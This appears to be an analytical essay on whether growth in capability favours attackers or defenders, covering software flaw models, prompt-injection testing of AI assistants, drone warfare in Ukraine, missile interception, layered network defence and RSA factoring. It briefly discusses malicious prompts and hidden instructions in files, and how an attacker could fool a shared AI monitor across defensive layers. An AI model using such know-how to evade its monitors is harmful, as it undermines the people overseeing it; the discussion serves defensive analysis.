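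In the basic software model, ten units of effort find all ten flaws, but a real search may find the same flaw twice. If each unit of effort instead turns up one of the ten flaws at random, including those already found, finding all of them takes about 29 units on average. The expected number of zero-days still peaks at about 2.5, when each side spends seven units, but then declines slowly. It is 1.1 at 20 units per side and 0.4 at 30, and it never reaches zero.

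Correlated discoveries help the defender. In the extreme case, both sides find the same flaws in the same order, and an attacker that spends no more than the defender never gets a zero-day. Correlation can also arise because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each side has a 90% chance of finding each of five easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of five hard ones. Each side finds five flaws on average, just as it would with a 50% chance of finding each of the ten. But the attacker expects only 0.9 zero-days instead of 2.5, because both sides mostly find the easy flaws.

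Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized AI tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people working in their own ways do. In the short term, automation would then increase the number of flaws that both sides find, which helps attackers early on, but it would also increase the overlap between them, which helps defenders. They call the net effect ambiguous and suggest measuring how much the discoveries of different tools overlap.

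An attacker would have good reason to reduce the overlap between the weaknesses it finds and those the defender finds. If it knows which tool the defender uses, it can run the same tool, discard the results, and search less obvious places. The Allies' deception before Normandy served a similar purpose by making it harder for the Germans to put their troops where the attack would come.

Differences in difficulty also make a decline in zero-days a less reliable sign that the defender is winning. If both sides' effort grows from nothing, with the same easy and hard flaws to find, the expected number of zero-days rises to about 1.4 as the attacker finds easy flaws, then falls to about 0.8 as the defender catches up. It rises again to 1.25 as both sides start to find the hard flaws, and then falls for good. Someone who saw the first decline might conclude that the offensive phase was over, even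 though a second one was about to begin.

Neither model gives the real number of points on an attack surface, so a defender can't use either one to work out how far away the turn is. The software model does suggest a way to estimate that number. If two independent teams each find 50 flaws in the same program and 5 flaws are on both lists, each team has probably found about a tenth of the total, which would be about 500. With equal effort, the turn would come only when each side had found 250. If the teams use similar methods, their lists will overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low and the turn seem closer than it is.

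### An attack surface that keeps growing

Saturation requires a limited attack surface, and *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines what else it requires. The paper considers AI systems such as assistants that read documents and use tools, where an attack may be a malicious prompt or an instruction hidden in a file. The defender repeatedly tests the system and fixes the vulnerabilities it finds.

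The defender will eventually cover every attack on a finite surface if each uncovered attack has at least a fixed positive chance, ε, of being discovered in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. The last condition is a real concern for AI systems because further training can weaken safeguards. If there are N possible attacks, the chance that any remain uncovered after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

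If a defender has a 1% chance of finding each of 1,000 possible attacks in each round of testing, it has at least a 95% chance of finding them all within 991 rounds. With a million possible attacks, 1,682 rounds are enough for the same guarantee. But keeping the chance at 1% for each of a million attacks takes far more testing per round. If the defender can test only one randomly chosen attack per round, it needs about 7,500 rounds on average to cover 1,000 attacks and over 14 million to cover a million.

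Better repairs can make up for some of this. Many attacks exploit the same weakness, and a repair that removes it stops all of them. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into ten equal families, and finding any member lets the defender fix the whole family. Random testing then takes about 29 rounds on average to stop every attack, instead of 7,500. Saturation may therefore depend much more on the number of separate repairs needed than on the number of possible attacks.

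Majumdar and Chavan get a weaker result for an attack surface that keeps growing. If every attack has some chance of discovery once it becomes possible, the defender eventually covers each one. But the defender may never finish, because new attacks can become possible as fast as it covers old ones. For example, AI systems that accept longer inputs allow attacks that would not fit in shorter ones.

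In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the outcome then depends on whether effort grows faster than the supply of flaws. If a program with 10 flaws becomes one with 100, and each side's finds go from 5 to 50, the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 2.5 to 25, though they remain a quarter of all flaws. If effort grows faster than the number of flaws, the defender still reaches saturation eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise forecast that tools will decisively favor the defender in the long run only if the tools let it find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

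### Who gets there first

Both of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have a single round in which each side uses everything it has. In the software model, a flaw that both sides find counts as safe, even if the attacker found it months earlier and has already used it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth.

Who finds a flaw first can matter a great deal, and Majumdar and Chavan model the search as a race. If the attacker finds the flaw at rate a and the defender at rate d, the attacker's chance of finding it first is a / (a + d). This is the ratio form with m equal to 1, so doubling both rates leaves that chance unchanged. With ten flaws and equal rates, the attacker finds five of them first on average, however fast both sides become.

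The kind of scaling in this race depends on how we measure success. Suppose both sides start searching at the same time and at the same rate, and the defender immediately patches each flaw it finds.

| What the attacker wants | Effect of equal growth on both sides |
|---|---|
| Zero-days in hand on a particular date | Rise, then fall toward zero |
| Flaws found before the defender within a particular period | Rise toward half of all flaws, then level off |
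| Time in which it can use a flaw before the defender patches it | Falls throughout |

The later stage of OD-scaling, when growth favors the defender, assumes that the attacker can't do all the harm it wants before the defender catches up. A thief who can copy a file in minutes would care more about getting in first, and by that measure the defender's later advantage never arrives. Growth would help the defender from the start if the attacker were a spy who needed months of access.

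Attackers may also give up when the defense gets better. Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker see the defender's capabilities and then decide how much effort to spend. In their model, attacking stops being worthwhile once

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ is the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. On the attacker's side, v is the value of access per unit of time, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds flaws, and c is what that effort costs.

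If AI doubles the attacker's search speed and the rates at which the defender finds flaws and repairs break-ins, the left side quadruples while the right side only doubles. An attacker that used to have a 50% chance of breaking in would then choose a level of effort that gives it a 29% chance, and after another doubling it would not attack. The improvement comes entirely from faster repair, since the attacker's chance stays at 50% if both sides find flaws twice as fast but the defender repairs break-ins no faster than before. The result also assumes that the attacker weighs effort against benefit in this way and that the value of each hour of access stays the same.

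### Flaws the defender cannot find

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, both sides can reach the same points. But a defender may have a blind spot, a line of attack that the attacker can find and the defender cannot, however much the defender spends.

Suppose that one of the ten flaws in the software model is a blind spot, which the defender can't find. Under equal effort, the average number of zero-days still peaks at 2.5, but as both sides keep growing it ends at 1 instead of zero. An attacker that finds every flaw is then certain to have a zero-day, which is enough if it needs only one. In the invasion model, the attacker would have a similar advantage if it could concentrate more troops at a point than the defender can. If the attacker could bring 3 units to a point where the defender could fit only 1, and each defending unit stopped 2 attacking units, 1 unit would get through even a fully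 saturated line.

Such an advantage is a lead in quality, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think is harder to forecast than growth in quantity, partly because new kinds of force often require new tactics. Both sides develop these tactics in part by trial and error. Garfinkel and Dafoe also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's suggestion that finding and patching every flaw in a given piece of software will eventually be feasible. That would eliminate blind spots in the software, though not necessarily in its users or the hardware it runs on.

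The best protection against blind spots may be to combine automated tests, human testers and reports of real incidents, since each may catch what the others miss. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender with a suitable method must also keep using it. Suppose a method's chance of finding a certain flaw is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. A defender who keeps searching will eventually find the flaw. If the chances shrink faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the flaw will never be found.

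Incident reports can reveal flaws that no test would have found, but only after an attack has succeeded. A defender who notices the attack and works out what happened can then stop the attacker from using the same method again.

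## Whom has growth favored in war?

### Troops per kilometer

Military writers worried about gaps in defensive lines long before anyone wrote down a formula for them. They used the force-to-space ratio, which is the size of the defending force divided by the length of front it has to hold. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) found passing references to this ratio as early as the 1830s. It became a subject of study before the First World War, when European officers such as Wilhelm Balck and Jean Colin concluded that frontal assaults on machine guns and rapid-fire artillery would no longer work. An attacker would have to find a flank or a gap, so these officers tried to calculate how many men per meter a defender needed to avoid leaving either one.

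In the late 1930s, Liddell Hart argued on similar grounds that Poland had too few troops on its border to keep Germany out but that France had enough. France fell in 1940, and interest in the idea faded. He returned to it in 1960 with the argument described earlier, that a defender needs a minimum density of troops. Most estimates put this minimum near one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers of front. Above it, he thought, an attacker needs more than three times the defender's forces. The political scientist John Mearsheimer revived the idea in the 1980s, including in a 1988 article on whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion.

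This became a practical problem when NATO and the Soviet bloc began negotiating equal limits on their forces, because NATO was already close to the supposed minimum. If the minimum was real, cuts that left the two sides equal could still make invasion easier, which would be defensive scaling in reverse. A note from the research institute RAND called this level the "operational minimum" and judged that a defense close to the border would be questionable below it, though not impossible, even against an enemy of equal size.

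Biddle and colleagues concluded that no fixed minimum exists. Their model resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's, with an attacker that masses its forces and a defender that has to spread out, but in theirs the defender also rushes reserves to the point of attack once it finds out where that is. Terrain limits how many vehicles can attack along a narrow front at once, so the first assault is about equally strong whether the attacker's army is large or small. The defender's forward line, however, gets thinner as its army shrinks. Smaller armies on both sides therefore give the attacker a bigger initial advantage.

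The calculations cover an 850-kilometer front and count forces in armored vehicles, with an infantry squad and its carrier counting as one. By this count, NATO would have had about 37,000 after the proposed treaty. When the two sides are equal, the attacker takes gradually more ground as both shrink, with no sudden collapse at any density. Below roughly 10,000 to 15,000 vehicles, the trend reverses because the attacker has too few troops to hold the ground it takes. Growth in both armies therefore favors the attacker at first and the defender later, which is a mild form of OD-scaling.

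The effect is mild only because the defender changes its methods. In the model, a defender with more than 50,000 vehicles does best by keeping almost 80% of them forward and trying to stop the attack early. A small army does better with deep positions, large reserves and frequent counterattacks, which force the attacker to use troops to protect its flanks. Biddle and colleagues also ran the model with a defender that kept the shallow positions suited to a force of 45,000. When this defender had fewer than about 40,000 vehicles, the attacker consistently broke through, except when both armies were almost too small to fight. Liddell Hart's minimum may therefore apply to a defender that fails to adapt.

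Relative strength mattered more than the density of forces in some of these calculations. An attacker with twice as many vehicles as the defender gained about 100 kilometers when the defender had about 50,000. When each side had about 25,000, the attacker gained less than 50 kilometers. A treaty that removed the attacker's advantage could therefore help the defender even if it left the front much more thinly held.

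Biddle and colleagues checked their equations against a detailed battle simulation called JANUS rather than against past invasions. The two agreed, which makes it less likely that the equations leave out something JANUS includes, but both could be wrong about how commanders behave when a line begins to break.

### Drones over Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have added huge numbers of small drones to a front that already had mines, trenches and artillery. Ukraine planned to produce 7 million drones in 2026 and Russia hoped to produce 7 to 9 million, according to *Three Wars in Ukraine (Part 1)*. The front is more than 700 miles long (Myre 2026, *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*). If all those drones went to the front, each side would have about 17 to 22 per kilometer every day. The real number must be lower, because these are production targets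 and some drones fly far beyond the front. A quarter as many would still give each side at least four per kilometer every day.

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the area where drones are likely to find and strike them. In October 2025, vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometers of the front, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. In *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, the Institute for the Study of War (2026) put the zone's depth at 15 to 25 kilometers in May 2026 and described it as expanding. By October, Myre described a band 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometers) wide on both sides of the front. Observers may draw the zone's edge differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to its growth.

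Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army has been able to mass enough infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front for a major breakthrough, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The analysis site Re: Russia attributes the stalemate to drones, which make it almost impossible to concentrate a large force without the enemy detecting and attacking it. Yet few soldiers hold the ground. Ukrainian strongpoints are thinly manned, with Russian ones scattered among them, and neither side has a continuous line.

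Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model helps explain how such a thin defense can hold. In the earlier example of a ten-point front with one unit on each side, the attacker sent its whole unit to one point and got 0.8 units through. If drones prevent it from gathering more than 0.2 units at any point, the 0.1 units defending each point are just enough to stop the attack. In this example, drones let the defender saturate the front with a fifth of the troops it would otherwise need.

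The deadlock is partly an effect of quantity, since watching every kilometer takes many drones. But drones also change the success function. Gaps in the line used to be dangerous because an attacker could mass forces in secret, and drones remove that ability. The deadlock therefore isn't a clean test of what happens when both sides simply acquire more of the same thing.

Russia advanced 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia took 31–34% more territory that year than in 2024, which implies about 10 square kilometers a day in 2024. For 2026, Ukraine's army chief put Russia's gains at about 1,700 square kilometers (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*), while Russia claimed 6,500.

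| Period | Russian advance, square kilometers per day |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About 10 |
| 2025 | 13.2 |
| January–April 2026, without areas Russia had only infiltrated | 2.9 |
| 2026 to early December, by Ukraine's count | About 5 |

These figures come from different counts, and Re: Russia cautions that the Institute for the Study of War's count is usually the most favorable to Ukraine. But even Russia claims that its forces advanced less than 20 square kilometers a day in 2026, in a country of about 600,000 square kilometers.

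Drones alone probably did not cause the deadlock in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War dates the deadlock to late 2023, but Ukraine's counteroffensive had already stalled that summer in deep minefields covered by artillery, when both armies had far fewer drones than they did later. Russia then advanced faster in 2025 than in 2024, even though drones were everywhere by then.

Part of the reason was that Russia found ways to attack through the kill zone. Groups of one to three soldiers slipped between Ukrainian positions, gathered behind them, and attacked from there. Russian drone units also struck the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops. These tactics helped Russia take the city of Pokrovsk, though the campaign lasted 22 months. Drones had made it harder for attackers to mass troops but easier to cut off a defender's supplies, and in 2025 the second effect seems to have partly offset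 the first.

The slowdown in 2026 came as Ukraine gained a lead in drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine had been killing the operators of Russia's best drone unit since August 2025. It also struck supply routes more than 100 kilometers behind the front, and Russian troops suddenly lost access to the Starlink satellite network. Ukraine began to attack with armored vehicles again, and in March some of them got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. These attacks suggest that attackers can advance on a drone-saturated front if they have better drones and can suppress the other side's for a while in one place.

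Ukraine's counterattacks also resemble what Biddle and colleagues recommend for a thinly held front. Russia had to choose between defending against them and reinforcing its main offensive, and it probably moved elite units south partly in response.

Obstacles still matter. *Three Wars in Ukraine* describes wire and concrete anti-tank barriers that slow Russian soldiers in the open. Most of the soldiers die while crossing, and drones or defenders find the rest soon after. The obstacles give drones time to arrive, and the drones keep anyone from clearing the obstacles. Each makes the other more effective, so it would be misleading to credit separate shares of the deadlock to drones and barriers.

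How much manpower matters is less clear. In *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield* (2026), a February interview from the British defense institute RUSI, a speaker for the institute said that manpower was no longer the critical factor. Yet Russia's losses have reportedly exceeded its recruitment since December 2025, about when its advance slowed. In early 2026 it was recruiting about 940 soldiers a day but needed at least 1,100 to meet its annual target. A shortage of infantry might have slowed the advance even if neither side had improved its drones.

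Attackers' casualties per unit of territory, one of the more concrete measures of the balance, also rose. Re: Russia estimates that Russia suffered roughly 100 killed and wounded for each square kilometer it gained in 2025. Russian forces seized or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometers in November 2026, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported in Smart and Pfarrer's *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff estimated Russian losses that month at 68,104, or about 350 per square kilometer. Ukraine has reasons to overestimate its enemy's losses, but a more than threefold rise is hard to explain that way unless the exaggeration also grew.

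Attack became much harder for Russia while both sides were adding drones. But Ukraine was also pulling ahead in drones and Russia was running short of soldiers, which may partly explain the change. Stronger evidence for defensive scaling is that neither army, even the one ahead in drones, has made a large breakthrough since 2023.

### Missiles and interceptors

A missile attack may favor the attacker more and more as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, in which an attacker fires A missiles at a target and the defender divides D interceptors equally among them. Each missile then faces D/A interceptors. If each interceptor has an independent chance P of destroying its missile, the missile survives them all with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). A missile that survives hits the target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is therefore

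E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, each missile faces as many interceptors as before. The same share gets through, so twice as many missiles hit. For a warship that one or two hits could sink, this growth favors the attacker, and the advantage does not later shift to the defender.

The defender has to stop a larger share of a larger attack to keep the expected number of hits constant. The table assumes that interceptors work 80% of the time, that every missile they miss hits the target, and that the defender aims for no more than one expected hit.

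| Missiles | Interceptors per missile | Total interceptors | Total if each missile gets a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 14 | 17 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 286 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 4,292 | 4,469 |

With every tenfold increase in missiles, the defender needs about 1.4 more interceptors per missile. To land one hit, an attacker needs 70% as many missiles as the defender has interceptors in the smallest contest, but only 23% as many in the largest.

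The defender could escape this pattern by blocking every path to the target with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call a virtual wall. They doubt this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. A ship can also store and launch only a limited number. Missile defense therefore probably lacks saturation, one of the four conditions from which they derive OD-scaling.

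However, the formula assumes that the defender commits all its interceptors at once. Suppose it can fire one at each missile, see whether it worked, and fire again only if it missed. With the same 80% success rate, the first round destroys about 800 of 1,000 missiles and the second destroys about 160 of the remaining 200. Five rounds take about 1,250 interceptors on average and leave an expected 0.3 hits. Against ten missiles, two rounds take an average of 12 interceptors and leave an expected 0.4 hits. The defender needs only about 1.2 interceptors per missile in either case, so most of the offensive scaling disappears.

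A defender needs time to take another shot at a missile that the first interceptor missed, and may not have it against a fast missile or a large salvo that arrives all at once. A larger attack can therefore still favor the attacker, even if the defender has plenty of interceptors.

The formula can also overestimate the defense, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. If 5% of missiles can evade every interceptor of a given type, perhaps by maneuvering in a way that the interceptors' guidance cannot follow, 50 out of 1,000 will get through however many of those interceptors the defender fires.

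Iran's attacks on Israel show how hard it is to test the formula on real salvos. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, and the Israeli military said that Israel and its allies stopped 99% of them. That October, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and satellite images later showed around thirty impacts at a single air base. Over twelve days in June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, and the Israeli military reported an 86% interception rate.

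The attacks differed in more than size, so they don't show that larger attacks made defense less effective. The April 2024 attack consisted mostly of drones and cruise missiles, which take hours to arrive and give defenders several chances to shoot. Israel also lets missiles fall if they are heading for open ground, so not every impact is a failure of defense. In June 2025, Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran's launchers, and Iran's salvos became smaller as the war went on. The formula does not account for a defender destroying missiles before launch.

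Interceptor stocks became a concern during the June fighting. Press reports the following month estimated that the United States had used 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, about a quarter of its supply. In a long exchange, the defender has to decide how many interceptors to save. Suppose it has 200 that each work 80% of the time. If it fires two at each of 100 missiles, it can expect only 4 to get through, but a second salvo of 100 will meet no defense. If it fires one at each missile in both salvos, it can expect a total of 40 to get through instead of 104. An attacker that hides how many missiles it has left can make this choice much harder.

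### Would drone swarms behave like missiles?

Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider attacks by large swarms of armed drones. In one scenario, from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, millions of cheap drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. If the defender relies on its own swarm, the contest looks much like missile defense, with each defending drone trying to destroy an attacker before it gets close. More drones on both sides would then mean more hits on the defender, at least at first.

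Unlike missiles, defending drones can hover near the target while they wait for attackers. They can also coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in succession. Hovering makes it easier to cover every approach to the target, and a drone that survives its first fight can detect which attackers remain, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for drones than for missiles. They conclude that it is plausible, but far from certain, that growth on both sides would eventually favor defenders. Their analysis would be less relevant, they add, if defenders mainly used guns or weapons that affect a whole area.

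The war in Ukraine doesn't settle the question. Both sides use drones to hunt drones, which supports the idea that drones can defend against drones. But they are fighting over a front hundreds of miles long, while Garfinkel and Dafoe ask about a compact target. A carrier is a much smaller area to defend than a front, so a defender might saturate it with far fewer drones, but the attacker can also concentrate its whole force there.

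### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that technology has seldom shifted the balance much, even when it made both sides vastly more capable. The main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The death rate varies greatly from year to year, but Tabarrok sees almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

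Tabarrok adds two examples from outside conventional war. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have not overwhelmed the internet. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly as fast as the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Tabarrok thinks this record places the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be different.

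The proposed explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. If a technology makes attack easier, everyone can attack more easily but is also easier to attack, so the balance of power may barely change.

Tabarrok's follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds an economic argument. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier. The drones would therefore probably never cause the full $10 billion in damage. In general, potential victims can justify spending more to stop a new weapon when it threatens more damage.

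This is a good reason not to assume that defenders will fail to respond, but it only applies if a countermeasure exists and there is enough time to buy it. Even then, a defender that has to spend $9 billion to save a $10 billion ship from an attacker who spent $10,000 has lost most of the ship's value.

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. On the Western Front in the First World War, defense was strong and millions died fighting over a few miles of ground. In 1940, Germany conquered France in six weeks, with far fewer deaths. Easier attack can therefore lead to fewer deaths. Better care for infections and wounds may also have offset the effect of deadlier weapons on the death rate, as one reader pointed out in reply to Tabarrok.

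Scholars disagree about whether easy attack makes war more likely. Van Evera and others believed it does, but James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that, for changes in military technology and organization, the historical record suggests the reverse. If the direction of the effect is in doubt, a flat death rate can't show that the offense-defense balance stayed the same.

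Ben Stewart made a related objection in reply to Tabarrok. Castles favored defenders until cannons made them obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire later helped defenders again. Anyone who claims that the balance rarely changes has to explain these cases. Stewart thinks Tabarrok's evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that shifts in the balance are not the main influence on how often and how intensely countries fight. This conclusion seems right, but it leaves open whether technology makes particular attacks easier.

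A stable average over six centuries would not have helped a country that fell during an exception. An attacker that needs only one victory can benefit from a temporary advantage. Another reply mentions the Mongols, whose better logistics gave them an advantage for about sixty years. Other armies could eventually learn from the Mongols, but by then many of the states they had conquered no longer existed.

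The explanation that attackers must also defend themselves fails for someone who wants only to destroy. Wei Dai pointed this out about Tabarrok's opening example, a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon and has no territory or computers to protect. David Manheim agreed that the explanation fits many past conflicts, but argued that if mutual vulnerability kept the balance stable, biological weapons should cause more worry, not less, because they are clearly asymmetric. Chris Said added that even if AI made vaccines easy to design, they might not keep up, because people could have to take a separate vaccine for each of hundreds of new viruses.

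The pseudonymous writer Gwern questioned whether the historical record could reveal such dangers. A few countries could have built nuclear weapons designed to spread lasting radioactive contamination over much of the earth, but they had no practical reason to, so nothing like it appears in the graph. Fewer than ten governments have ever had this choice, and for less than a century, so their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of people could do something comparable.

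A test of scaling would need to compare small wars with large ones fought in similar ways, and none of this evidence does. The closest long-run comparison Garfinkel and Dafoe mention is by Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay, who suggest that defense may be harder in fights between small groups, such as hunter-gatherer bands, than in wars between countries. That would be consistent with defensive scaling, but countries also have fortifications, roads and standing armies, so the difference may have little to do with size.

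## When can a little more defense offset much more attack?

In missile defense, a tenfold larger attack required only about 1.4 more interceptors per missile, but the defender had to buy them for every missile because each interceptor works only once. A firewall or password check can work against many intruders, so if attacks on a computer network grow tenfold, the defender may need only about three more such barriers in all. Encryption can favor the defender even more, since doubling the length of a key can multiply an attacker's work a billionfold.

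### More attempts or better attempts

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a network with several layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls, antivirus software and limits on what each user may do. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past every layer. If each of n layers fails with probability p, one attempt gets past them all with probability p^n. When attackers make N attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

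L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

This formula combines two familiar claims about computer security. Lohn's broader survey of such claims lists the need to penetrate all the defenses as an advantage for defenders, and the need for only one success as an advantage for attackers. The exponent n represents the first claim and the exponent N the second, and n has far more effect.

Suppose each layer of defense is weak and fails 43% of the time. Ten layers hold the risk from five attempts to about 0.1%. If the attackers instead make five million attempts, 27 layers keep the risk below 0.1%, so less than three times as many layers offset a millionfold increase in attempts. Doubling both sides of the original case, to ten attempts against 20 layers, cuts the risk from about 0.1% to about one in two million.

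AI might also make each attempt more likely to succeed. If attackers get through each layer 80% of the time, a single attempt against 27 layers succeeds about 0.2% of the time, and a thousand attempts have a 91% chance of at least one breach. The table shows how many attempts give attackers a 50% chance of at least one breach.

| Layers | Each fails 43% of the time | Each fails 60% of the time | Each fails 80% of the time |
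|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 114 | 6 |
| 20 | 15 million | 19,000 | 60 |
| 30 | 69 billion | 3.1 million | 560 |

Against ten layers, raising each layer's failure rate from 43% to 80% helps the attacker about as much as making 500 times as many attempts. Against 27 layers, it helps as much as making about 19 million times as many, because the attacker gains at every layer and the gains multiply. Many weak layers therefore protect well against more attacks but poorly against better ones. Keeping the total risk from five million of the better attempts to 0.1% would take about 100 layers. That may be impractical because, as Lohn points out, each layer can slow down work or annoy users. An exposed web service may have only two layers, which would let through 18% of attempts if each failed 43% of the time.

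Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate, which is a cautious choice if only the average is known. Two layers that each fail half the time let through 25% of attempts, while two that fail 20% and 80% of the time let through only 16%. Averaging over attackers, however, understates the risk. Suppose 99% of the five million attempts beat each layer 43% of the time, and the other 1% beat it 80% of the time. The average is 43.4%, for which the formula gives a 0.08% risk of a breach with 27 layers. But the better 50,000 attempts would produce about 120 breaches.

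### Attackers who take time, and attackers who learn

A layer can also help by delaying an intruder long enough for someone to notice. In Lohn's second version of the model, an intruder needs time τ to get past a layer, and the defender detects intruders at rate λ. The chance of passing one layer undetected is e^(−λτ), which replaces p. If λτ is 1, an intruder gets past each layer undetected 37% of the time.

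An equal speed-up on both sides leaves λτ unchanged but lets attackers make more attempts per month. Offsetting a thousandfold speed-up on both sides takes about seven more layers. The defender does much worse if only the attackers speed up. An intruder that becomes ten times as fast gets past each layer 90% of the time, so 20 layers give no more protection than two did before.

Lohn doubts that AI can speed up every step of an attack. An attacker who sends a deceptive email still has to wait for someone to open it, and can't steal files faster than the network can carry them. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. This delay helps the defender, unlike the slow manager's delay in the earlier example of shutting down a network.

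Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous. In the first version of the model, every attempt starts from scratch, so an attacker facing 27 layers that each fail with probability p = 0.43 needs nearly eight billion attempts on average. If the attacker can instead keep using whatever got it past a layer, it fails (1 − p)/p times on average before beating each layer, or about 36 times in all. The number of failures then grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so the defender loses its exponential advantage.

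The defender can regain that advantage by detecting attackers during these failures and repairing whatever they have broken. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability u, Lohn puts an attacker's chance of getting through undetected at u^(n(1 − p)/p). In the paper's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to beat. If the defender detects 5% of attempts, the chance that any attacker gets through undetected is below 5%.

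That result is too optimistic, because the formula assumes every attacker fails the average number of times, and some of the 100,000 will fail fewer times than that. If each attempt has a 5% chance of beating the layer and each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker has about a 51% chance of getting past a layer. About one attacker in 22,000 would get past all 15 layers, so the defender should expect four or five breaches. The defender would need 22 layers to bring the risk of any breach below 5%.

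Lohn's main conclusion still holds after this correction, since it takes only seven more layers to hold off 100,000 attackers. But the correction changes which improvement helps most. Lohn calculates that doubling any one of the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the detection rate would reduce the risk to around one in 100 million. With luck included, doubling the layers to 30 reduces the risk to about 0.02%, while doubling either of the others leaves it at about 1%.

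The model also leaves out information sharing among attackers, which would hurt the defender, and the chance that a repair prompted by one attacker also stops others, which would help the defender.

### Layers that fail together

All these results assume that layers fail independently. Suppose one attempt in a million finds a weakness that bypasses every layer, such as a flaw in the operating system they all run on or a stolen administrator password. Five million attempts then have a 99% chance of at least one breach, whether the defender has 27 layers or 270. After about the seventeenth layer, the shared weakness is a bigger risk than all the layers failing independently, so adding more layers barely helps.

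Such weaknesses are common enough that Lohn's survey includes both systemic vulnerabilities and "common mode failures", in which many systems fail for the same reason. AI could add to them. If a defender uses the same AI model to monitor every layer, an attacker that can fool the model at one layer may be able to fool it at the others.

The attempts may not be independent either, which would help the defender. Today's worms and networks of hijacked computers mostly repeat one technique, so a target that withstands the first attempt will usually withstand the next million. Lohn's model describes AI attackers creative enough to make each attempt different. But if a million copies of one AI system tend to think of the same ideas, their attempts may amount to only a few thousand independent ones.

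### What a longer key buys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes, so an attacker who can factor the product can read every message encrypted with it.

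The length of an RSA key is the length of this product in bits, or binary digits. With ordinary methods of multiplication, the user's work in decrypting a message grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length makes decryption about eight times as slow. The best general method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers has long been the number field sieve. Its work grows approximately as

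W = exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln K)^(1/3) × (ln ln K)^(2/3))

where K is the number that the attacker wants to factor. This is slightly slower than exponential growth in the key's length but far faster than the growth in the user's work.

| Key length in bits | User's work | Attacker's work |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 35 billion |
| 4,096 | 96 | 3 × 10^22 |

The table starts at 896 bits because that is the current public factoring record. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on September 3, 2026. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the AI model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Factoring the 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring the 862-bit one. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude,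 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis ran the calculation on idle graphics processors.

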